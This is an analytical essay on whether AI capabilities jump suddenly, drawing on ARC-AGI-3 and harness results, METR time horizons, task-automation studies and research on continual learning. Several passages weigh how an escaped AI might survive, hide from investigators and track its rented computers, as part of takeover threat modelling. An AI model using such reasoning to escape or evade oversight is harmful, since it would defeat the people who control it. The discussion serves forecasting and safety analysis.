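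Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 and 130.0 in June 2024. Three months later, o1-preview scored 135.9.

earlier rate = (130.0 − 125.8) ÷ 1.27 years ≈ 3.3 points a year

size of the jump = (135.9 − 130.0) ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.8 years of earlier progress

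At the old rate, the index would have reached 135.9 in about April 2026, so o1-preview came roughly a year and a half ahead of trend. AI Impacts treats a jump of ten years or more as large, and this one was less than a fifth of that.

The estimate is fragile because the earlier rate comes from just two scores about fifteen months apart. If the true rate was twice as high, the lead shrinks to about eight months. The index also averages over many skills, so a leap in one raises it only a little. A test of reasoning alone might have shown a much bigger jump.

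One such test is ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 collection of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that making language models larger did little by itself to raise their scores, and that models that answer without reasoning first still did badly in March 2026. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to show a clear ability to solve new problems of this kind. On this test, reasoning does seem to be a capability that models lacked and then gained.

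But a crude version of the skill had existed for about two years. In 2022, researchers discovered that models reasoned better when prompted to work step by step. The foundation traces o1 back to this trick, which began as an outside addition to an existing model. OpenAI later developed it internally and sold it as a separate model. So a weaker version came first, as Christiano would expect, and anybody could use it. Yudkowsky could reply that in 2022 the trick had only a small part of its eventual effect.

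### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether an AI system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

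The score depends on how many moves the player needs:

score for a level = (moves a typical successful person needs ÷ moves the AI needs)²

| Moves the AI needs, compared with the person | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.25 times as many | 64% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Four times as many | 6% |

Only moves count toward the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty, while every exploratory move counts against it twice because of the squaring.

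Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. The player can't skip a level, so a model that gets stuck on the third can earn at most 20% for the game, even if it would have found the fourth and fifth easy.

Under these rules, a model that completed the first level of every game, using four times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.4% overall. The best models scored close to that at launch, so they may have learned something despite scoring under 1%. OpenAI estimates that even the average human tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

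The scores below come from a harder set of games that ARC Prize keeps mostly private.

| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC Prize's minimal one | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC Prize's minimal one | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | ARC Prize's minimal one | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's minimal one | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

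The squaring exaggerates the rise but doesn't account for most of it. Taking square roots gives a rough estimate of the underlying efficiency, which for the first four scores is 7%, 28%, 55% and 79%. On either scale, models went from almost no success to a good deal of it within six months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change", but by AI Impacts' measure the step was small. The best score had risen by about 30 points in the four months before Astra, or 7.4 points a month. Astra added another 32.5 points on the minimal set-up in six weeks. At the earlier rate that would have taken about four and a half months, so Astra was about three months ahead of an already very steep trend. Anyone who checked the scores only in March and September would have seen a jump rather than a fast climb, because they would have missed July's score.

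On any single game, the change may have been abrupt. ARC Prize had expected that an AI that solved a game would still need many more moves than a person. Instead, it found a pattern closer to all or nothing, in which a leading model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as people do. The overall score rises in stages, apparently because models come to understand different games at different times.

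### One missing component, added the same day

Astra's last gain, from 62.7% to 99.9%, came from the harness, not from a better model. A harness is the software that shows a model each position, carries out its moves and determines what it can see of its own past. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary, a step engineers call compaction.

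In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders say they were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored so badly on simple puzzle games. They found in July that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

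Astra gained far more from the same kind of help:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. With both the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

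This looks a lot like what the argument from uneven skills predicts. Astra could already work out the games, and a modest piece of software let it use that ability almost fully. In the Standard harness, Astra on low effort scored 17.5% and Sol scored 13.3%, so the two seemed about equally weak. The same sort of addition then raised Astra to 98% and Sol to 38%. The comparison is rough because Astra played a different, harder set of games, but there was clearly a large difference between the models that the Standard scores didn't show. Astra lacked very little besides a record of its own reasoning, while Sol must have lacked something else as well.

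But OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, so its customers already had the benefit. The test left them out because ARC Prize wanted to compare every company's model under the same simple conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. The jump in the score is a good illustration of what a late component could do, but it is poor evidence that AI in actual use recently gained one.

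A harness can also fill one gap in a model's skills and leave another unfilled. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games those researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, because the people who wrote it had supplied a skill the model lacked. In another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

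For the same reason, very high scores from specially built harnesses call for caution. Strands Agents, which publishes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with 30.16% officially. If that is true, most of what Astra needed in September was already available in July. But this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ARC Prize warns that people can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, so the score may partly reflect their understanding rather than the model's.

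Researchers disagree about which skill was lagging. OpenAI blames lost memory for much of Sol's trouble. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that planning matters less than perception, meaning how well a model turns a grid of numbers into a picture of objects in space. The foundation had concluded from its 97.1% result that perception wasn't the limit, since a model that couldn't make out the grid would have failed with any harness. All of them had access to a test designed to expose this weakness. It would be even harder to identify in advance which skill is holding back an ability nobody can test, such as surviving after an escape.

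The games are also a narrow sample of learning. ARC Prize points out that they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. A model that remembers what it did an hour ago in the same game may not retain what it learned until next month.

### Computer use, two years behind

Operating a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing is a lagging skill that can be followed over a longer period. Epoch AI reports that people complete about 73% of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld, typically in under two minutes each, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Models of the same generation were doing well on mathematics problems that most people can't solve.

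METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates how far AI's weaker skills lag behind its stronger ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimated how long people would need for each task in nine existing benchmarks, then used published scores to calculate a horizon for each leading model. For software, mathematics and science questions, the horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. For computer use, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

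These numbers are close to the invented case with a 24-month lag and four-month doublings. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or 23 months. If both trends continue, models will be able to do 50-hour software tasks by the time they can do one-hour computer tasks. As in that case, the lagging skill improves gradually, but the overshoot is still large.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused part of the delay. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them, and a better tool might fix them without making the model any smarter. METR doubts that this explains everything, because models did just as badly on WebArena, where they can read the underlying structure of a web page.

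Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR estimates that Tesla's system doubled its performance about every 20 months. In that time, a skill that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so its lead over driving would widen by a factor of 16. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the growth rates differed enough to produce very different gaps between skills.

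The comparison has the least evidence about weak skills. METR had few domains with short horizons, and it can't say whether such domains will catch up or stagnate. Many of its figures for how long tasks take people were estimates. For several benchmarks, it had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, and that tasks that are easy to score are easier to train on. A skill that nobody has a good test for may therefore be improving more slowly than anything METR measured.

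As of September 2026, METR still reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that trends in other domains were similarly exponential, and it expected time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best model for computer use, but a lead over other models doesn't show whether the gap between AI's computer-use and software skills has narrowed. If the gap had closed, that would be evidence against the constant lag that METR's figures implied.

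### Waves and tides

METR's software results suggest that automation could spread in a worrying way. Success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so at any time a model can do nearly all the short tasks and almost none of the long ones. As models improve, they can do longer tasks, and workers whose tasks were just beyond the previous limit might see AI go from useless to reliable fairly quickly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a crashing wave. In a rising tide, AI gets better at short and long tasks together, and workers can see the change coming.

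To find out which is more common, they took descriptions of job tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks that a language model might shorten by at least 10%. For each of 6,648 of these tasks, they wrote one or two realistic examples, and they gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes. The team collected over 60,000 ratings. They first announced the study in April 2026 and revised it in July.

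Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When a task took people ten times as long, a 60% success rate fell to about 53%. The same calculation on METR's data gives a slope four times as steep, which would take 60% down to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues couldn't detect any relationship between task length and success in roughly half of the 22 groups of jobs. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount. In the second quarter of 2024, the leading models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, rising to just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

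The difference in speed is easier to see for a single kind of task. Going from a 10% success rate to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, while going from 60% to 70% multiplies them by about 1.6. If the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 every 15 months, going from 10% to 90% takes about 12 years. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8, so the same change takes a little over seven doublings. That is about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, or just over four years if it doubles every seven.

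So even in a crashing wave, models take years to master a task. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) warns that workers could be blindsided by models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding "in just a few years". That would be fast for someone choosing a career, but it is much slower than the three-month transition that would leave people almost no time to learn from weaker systems.

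Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for their disagreement with METR. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed the slope. Errors in the reported task times could have flattened their own slope, but only implausibly large errors would account for the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the type of work is a more likely cause, because most of METR's tasks, such as finding a bug, have right and wrong answers, while many office tasks can be done well in several ways. This fits the arithmetic of repeated steps, since one wrong step is more likely to ruin a program than a memo.

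The study is weaker evidence about a lagging skill than its size suggests. Each example had to fit into a prompt along with all the information needed, and the models could answer in at most 700 words. The models didn't open files, operate software, deal with the same person over several days or remember the previous week's work. The study thus left out most of the skills that people suspect are holding AI back, so a model could do well on every example and still be unable to do the jobs the examples came from.

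A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in its parts. If models went from complete failure to complete success on each of the 6,648 tasks in a single day, with those days spread evenly over ten years, the overall success rate would rise by 10 percentage points a year without any visible jump. Mertens and colleagues collected too few ratings per task to track any one task across successive models. Their result is strong evidence against a sudden takeover of office work in general, but only weak evidence against sudden changes in particular skills.

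They forecast that models will complete most of these tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes progress continues at the recent rate.

### Do skills rise together?

An AI company that improves its model usually reports better scores on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI used the data behind its index to compare how 17 benchmarks rank different models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

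Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes models' benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mixture of scores that accounts for the most variation. A single component accounted for about half of the variation. Every major benchmark had a positive weight in it, so a model that did better on one tended to do better on the rest. A weaker second component, barely distinguishable from chance, separated models good at acting on a computer from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it.

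Other researchers have found different numbers of underlying abilities in language models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, and Ilic found one the same year. The number depends partly on which tests and models are included. Epoch AI also notes that comparing models released years apart inflates the correlations, because a much newer model beats an old one at almost everything.

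Models can share a strong common factor and still be very uneven, because correlations compare models with each other and not with people. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 6, 7 and 8 in computer use. The models rank the same on both tests, but all three are far better at mathematics. If every model scores zero on some skill, that skill can't affect the rankings at all. The common factor means that measured skills tend to move in the same direction, which is compatible with METR's finding that some of them are 50 times behind.

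Epoch offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers companies' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but not conclusive.

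The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters most for skills that customers don't pay for, such as hiding from investigators. In the deep world, hiding will improve along with everything else, and people should see clumsy attempts at it in ordinary models. In the contingent world, steady progress in programming and mathematics is a poor guide to how well models can hide.

High general scores have also not made models good at everything a job requires. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index. Something that matters in real work is missing from the models, from the benchmarks, or from both.

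### Smoother or sharper than the truth

Some of the apparent jumps come from the way people design tests. The ARC Prize Foundation builds its ARC-AGI tests to measure what current AI still can't do, and makes a new one as models improve. Scores on each version therefore start near zero, and any success looks like the sudden arrival of a new skill. Epoch suspects that people also pay more attention to a benchmark if the best models do badly on it. A test on which scores started at 40% and rose to 60% attracts less notice.

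How suddenly scores rise also depends on the range of difficulty in a test. If all the questions are about equally hard, models will fail most of them until they are good enough and then soon pass nearly all of them. Epoch draws a curve for each benchmark showing the score expected of a model with a given index value. On the steepest curves, a slight gain in general ability brings a large gain in score. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, the same progress raises the score more gradually.

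Averages do the opposite, as the Epoch Capabilities Index may have done with o1-preview. The benchmarks in the index also change. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven of the benchmarks Epoch had recently started tracking by July also feed into the index. New tests keep the index useful after models have mastered the old ones, but they can also change the trend that people measure a jump against.

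*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem: AI ability has no unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Going from 125 to 130 on an index may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from 130 to 135. Measuring jumps in years has the same problem. The estimate that o1-preview was a year and a half ahead of trend assumes that the 5.9 points it added are comparable to the 4.2 points gained over the previous fifteen months. If a point represents less improvement at the higher end of the scale, the true lead was smaller.

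The same results can make progress look fast or slow, depending on the measure. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in METR's trend for software. In the same data, the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Task length grew so quickly because success hardly depended on it, so a small improvement at every length let models reach a given success rate on much longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues prefer the failure rate as a measure of speed, since a slight rise in a nearly flat curve of success against task length would give an extremely short doubling time while adding almost no useful work.

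## Continual learning as the present test case

Reasoning had largely caught up before most people wrote down how they expected that to happen. Continual learning, or lasting learning after training ends, still lags badly, so people are making forecasts about it without knowing the outcome. Researchers often name it first among the things current models lack, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero on a similar ability.

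### Why lessons disappear

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers, so the weights store everything the model has permanently learned. A company freezes the weights when it releases the model, so nothing a customer tells the model will change them.

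Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why companies do this. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Some customers would also deliberately teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones could eventually make it forget its original training.

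Freezing the weights also saves money, because one copy can serve many customers at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, points out that this saving disappears if each customer's conversations produce a different set of weights.

A model can still learn within a conversation from the text in its context window, which researchers call in-context learning. A few examples can teach it a new notation or writing style. The essay estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds a 300-page book, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about 25 novels. But when the session ends, the window empties and the weights are unchanged. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people can follow a conversation and recall their distant past but cannot form new memories.

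### Patel's two forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel ran into this problem while making his podcast. He spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and explained what was wrong, its suggestions improved after about four paragraphs, but by the next session it had lost everything it had learned about his style.

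Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written instructions. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions. He guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

But he expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once somebody solves continual learning. A company could deploy copies of one model in thousands of different jobs and combine what they learned, which human workers cannot do. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

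Patel still expected plenty of warning before the skill arrived, because he wrote in the same essay that companies would hurry to release "a broken early version". He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. One example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understood his channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that he expected continual learning to develop as in-context learning had. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could pick up a task from a few examples, but developers were still improving that ability five years later. He thought laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

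He also doubted that the first company to make progress would leave the rest behind. Rivals could learn how the feature worked by using it, and earlier advantages of this kind had done little to reduce competition. Combining the experience of more and more copies would probably bring diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but the next thousand would mostly meet the same problems. If each tenfold increase in the number of copies made the combined model 25% better, going from a thousand copies to a million would only about double its performance.

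The two essays mostly agree. In June, Patel described how much a full solution would be worth, and in December he still accepted that one appearing suddenly would decide the contest. The December essay is mainly about how the solution will arrive. Five to ten years after a first release in 2026 is 2031 to 2036, which includes his earlier date of 2032.

But if the path is that long, there may be no discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI labour is worth $100 billion a year without continual learning and $10 trillion with it. If the whole gain arrives in one year, the value grows a hundredfold in that year. If the gain is spread evenly over eight years, the value would grow by about 78% a year. That would still be extraordinary, but people would have several years of experience with weaker systems. Those systems might still be very superhuman at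 other things, since programming and mathematics would keep improving while memory caught up.

The essays differ more on whether continual learning is the last missing skill. In June, Patel thought it might be enough for superintelligence. In December, he predicted that by 2030 laboratories would have made significant progress on it and earned hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would then find AI still needed "X, Y, and Z". The two views do not quite contradict each other, because the learning he imagines in 2030 is still below human level. However, people had already been wrong to think that general understanding, learning from a few examples, or reasoning was the last missing skill, so continual learning may not be the last either.

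### Whether research could shorten the wait

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, agreed with much of the June essay. But he gave even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the reply, in which Kokotajlo expected AI to program better than any person by about early 2028. It would then speed up AI research and eventually take it over, so an innovation that seemed due in 2032 might arrive before the end of 2028.

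Like Patel, Kokotajlo expects a poor version of continual learning before a good one. In *AI 2027*, developers train their models on new data, including records of recent work, at first every week and later every day. They use this clumsy method in early 2027 and replace it with a better one around the middle of the year. The transition takes roughly half a year in the scenario, compared with 5 to 10 years in Patel's forecast. If companies need a year to test a new tool and decide how to use it, the poor version in the scenario will be out of date before they finish.

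Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. A reader replies in a comment below *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the automated researchers would only have to speed up the usual research process. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and AI takes over nearly all programming within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take 1 to 3.

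That is about a fivefold speed-up, which requires programming and analysis to take up most of the time in research. Suppose a ten-year project is half programming and analysis and half waiting for training runs. Making the first half ten times faster cuts the project to five and a half years, and even doing it instantly leaves five. To finish in two years, AI would also have to find ways to learn as much from fewer or shorter runs.

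The same comment suggests that a group of AI agents could learn even if no single agent can. Agents working at many companies would notice what they were bad at. Other agents would build practice exercises for those skills, and the developer would train the next version on them. If the group needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a new job, but had 20,000 copies gathering that experience, it would learn the job in a twentieth of the time a person takes.

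This works best for jobs that many copies can do at once. The comment gives winning a war as a counterexample, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Hiding from investigators is also hard to learn this way. An AI could practise parts of it in simulation, but if it sent out a thousand escaped copies to learn from real pursuers, people would probably notice some of them.

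A single idea could also end the wait. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied to Patel that limits like this one last "until one day someone discovers a magic trick", and gave the training of reasoning models as an example. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI had about two years to find that idea, commit to it and build o1, and that building it took only about four months once people knew it worked. He offers no evidence for the four-month figure, but if he is right, a company could turn a convincing internal result into a product before outsiders could prepare, even though a cruder public version had existed for years.

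### Keeping notes instead

Companies already sell several substitutes for memory that don't change the model's weights. A chat product can summarise past conversations in a short profile and put it in the context window when the next one begins. A programming agent can read a file of project instructions each time it starts. With retrieval, software searches documents outside the model and adds the relevant passages to the window. When a long task nearly fills the window, the system can replace the history with a summary. Transformer compares these methods to *Memento*, a film about a man who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

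A summary saves space by discarding detail. Say an agent produces 200,000 tokens of work a day and has a window of a million tokens. If it keeps everything, the window fills in five days. If it reduces each day's work to 2,000 tokens, the window lasts 500 days, but the agent discards 99% of the record and has to guess which 1% will matter. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement they had worked hard on together because its summary hadn't recorded the reason for it.

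Mowshowitz thinks such problems have fairly ordinary solutions. The agent could write the reason beside the relevant line of code, so that it sees the reason before making a change. For writing, Patel could give the model his past corrections at the start of each session. A method called Context-Folding goes further by training the model to manage its own context window. The agent opens a separate branch for each part of a task and keeps only a short summary when that part is finished, which cuts the active context to about a tenth.

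Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks better versions of these methods will be enough. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he accepts that language models will not learn as people do but has no doubt that they will learn continually. He objects to the goal of making AI more human, and compares today's developers to engineers who are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737 and have no reason to study birds. Models already infer a lot from a little context, and he expected this ability to seem "magical" within about 18 months as they grew more powerful.

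The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him, since GPT-6 Astra scored far higher once its harness kept a better record of its reasoning. But that record had to last for only one game, while Patel's video editor would have to remember and build on six months of work.

Others think a model cannot learn everything it needs through notes, even with unlimited space. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model may need ideas far outside anything it can already represent, and that a bigger context window would not help. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning may mostly recombine what a model already has, while changing the weights could give it new concepts. Nobody has shown where this limit lies, and a model that writes notes, tests them and invents its own tools may get much further than one that only reads a file.

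How much poor memory limits an AI system depends on the kind of memory a task needs. An escaped system can keep its account numbers and a list of its rented computers in an ordinary file, so remembering those facts is hardly an obstacle today. Learning to recognise a new investigator's methods from a few narrow escapes is closer to learning the saxophone, which takes practice as well as notes. If AI systems can survive with good records alone, their memory already lags much less than tests of the model without such records suggest.

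### Changing the weights

Catastrophic forgetting may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, argues that earlier work on the subject was misleading because it used small networks. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Lampinen notes that developers now train a large model in several very different stages, first on huge amounts of text and later on conversations and problems with rewards. This would not work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before.

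He cites studies in which larger models forgot less, partly because the changes that different tasks required overlapped less. In other studies, a network that seemed to have forgotten a task still held most of the relevant information, and researchers could recover the skill by retraining only its final layers. Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. The results may depend on how different the new material is from the old and on whether developers mix in old examples.

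Lampinen sees the greater weakness in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have practised a huge number of tasks but still don't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as one might expect from that experience. A model could pass every test of remembering old material and still have this problem.

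One method, context distillation, makes a lesson permanent by training the model to give the same answers without its notes as it gives with them. Lampinen thinks combining this with retrieval and better notes may be enough. If it isn't, developers may have to remove the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights, since human memory works over every period from milliseconds to a lifetime.

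Google researchers have been trying to remove that boundary. Their Titans design, from December 2024, adds a small network to a language model as a long-term memory. The memory's weights keep changing while the model is in use:

new memory weights = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory weights + update

The memory network predicts one piece of information from another, such as an address from a name. When it is wrong, an update changes its weights to reduce the error, and a more surprising item generally produces a larger change. Part of each update carries over to the next, so the network also stores some of what follows a surprise. At a constant forgetting rate of 1%, the effect of an old update would fall to about 37% after a hundred further steps. In Titans the rate varies, because the model learns during its original training what to keep and what to forget.

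To recall something, the model queries the memory network and places the result in front of the text it is processing. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Titans, after extra training for the test, scored above 90% on a test that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens of text. The largest version had 760 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 had in 2019.

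Nested Learning, which some of the same researchers presented in November 2025, extends this idea to most of the model. An ordinary language model has one part that adapts to every new token but loses that information when the session ends, and another that never changes after training. The researchers' new design, Hope, adds blocks that update at different speeds between these two extremes. The fast blocks take in new information soon after it arrives, while the slow ones help preserve older knowledge.

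In the experiment closest to real learning, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. A model using ordinary in-context learning largely lost the first language after learning the second, while one with three levels of memory did nearly as well as if it had learned only one. Hope also scored above 90% on the scattered-facts test with 10 million tokens, again after extra training, though ordinary models were still better at recall from short texts.

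The largest Hope model the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters. They also replaced parts of an existing 8-billion-parameter model. The leading commercial models are probably at least a hundred times larger. The results come from the people who designed the system. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said Hope might be enough for continual learning, but that he doubted it.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model should update when. Human-level learning would require a system to collect its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The researchers had not tested whether Hope could learn new skills in realistic settings, so their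 results are better evidence about remembering than about the cumulative learning that Lampinen considers the main gap.

### The overhang argument

An overhang is unused ability that one missing piece could release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that language models may have one because they have two superhuman memories. Their weights contain more facts than a person could learn in several lifetimes, and their context windows can hold whole books word for word. The only missing piece is a way to move lessons from the context window into the weights. According to the essay, the path to AGI may be shorter than most people expect if methods like Titans and Hope work in large models.

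Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a rough idea of how big the effect could be in a June 2025 comment on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon train single models with 10²⁷:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If AI could learn as much from each calculation as a person does, one training run would contain over three thousand lifetimes of learning, and the resulting model would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. But Greenblatt doesn't assume this will happen. He thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, and says that learning efficiently from little experience might take a lot of computing. If AI needed a hundred times as many calculations as a person to learn the same amount, the same run would contain only 33 lifetimes.

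The essay makes its conclusion conditional on the new methods scaling up and no other major obstacle appearing. Patel rejects the second condition in the December forecast. A reader of the essay suggests another possible obstacle, a lack of suitable training data. Books and documents rarely show somebody failing, getting feedback and improving. Titans might already be able to learn in a crude way if someone trained it on examples of this process. Large companies could pay to collect such examples, so this obstacle might not last long.

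The argument also holds only if the two memories are of little use together until the missing connection arrives. This is doubtful, because notes and retrieval already connect them indirectly. A programming agent that reads last week's notes uses its vast knowledge and its recent experience together, though it loses many details. A better connection would make that agent more useful, but current products already provide some of the gain.

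Cost could make the gain more gradual still. Titans changes only a small added network, but Hope can change almost every weight in the model during a session, so each customer would need a separate version. The essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be ones where a developer can compute the changes in advance and share them among many users, which spreads the cost. It presents another possibility as more interesting, in which a company pays for its own model that keeps learning from its code and internal documents. This could be worthwhile where a single senior engineer costs over $200,000 a year. AI Impacts and Christiano would expect early versions to be limited or too expensive for most customers.

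The essay also compares continual learning to reasoning models, which many people credit with shortening the doubling time of METR's time horizons from about seven months to between four and five. The length of task a model can complete grows about 3.3-fold in a year with a seven-month doubling time, and about sixfold with a doubling time of four and a half months. A change of that size would give people much less time to prepare, but it would steepen the trend rather than release a whole overhang at once.

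### What companies have claimed

Some people at the leading companies expect quick progress. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, later predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The publication Transformer reported both remarks in January 2026, and also reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought a solution was three to five big papers away. Neither Amodei nor Douglas gave a result that outsiders could check.

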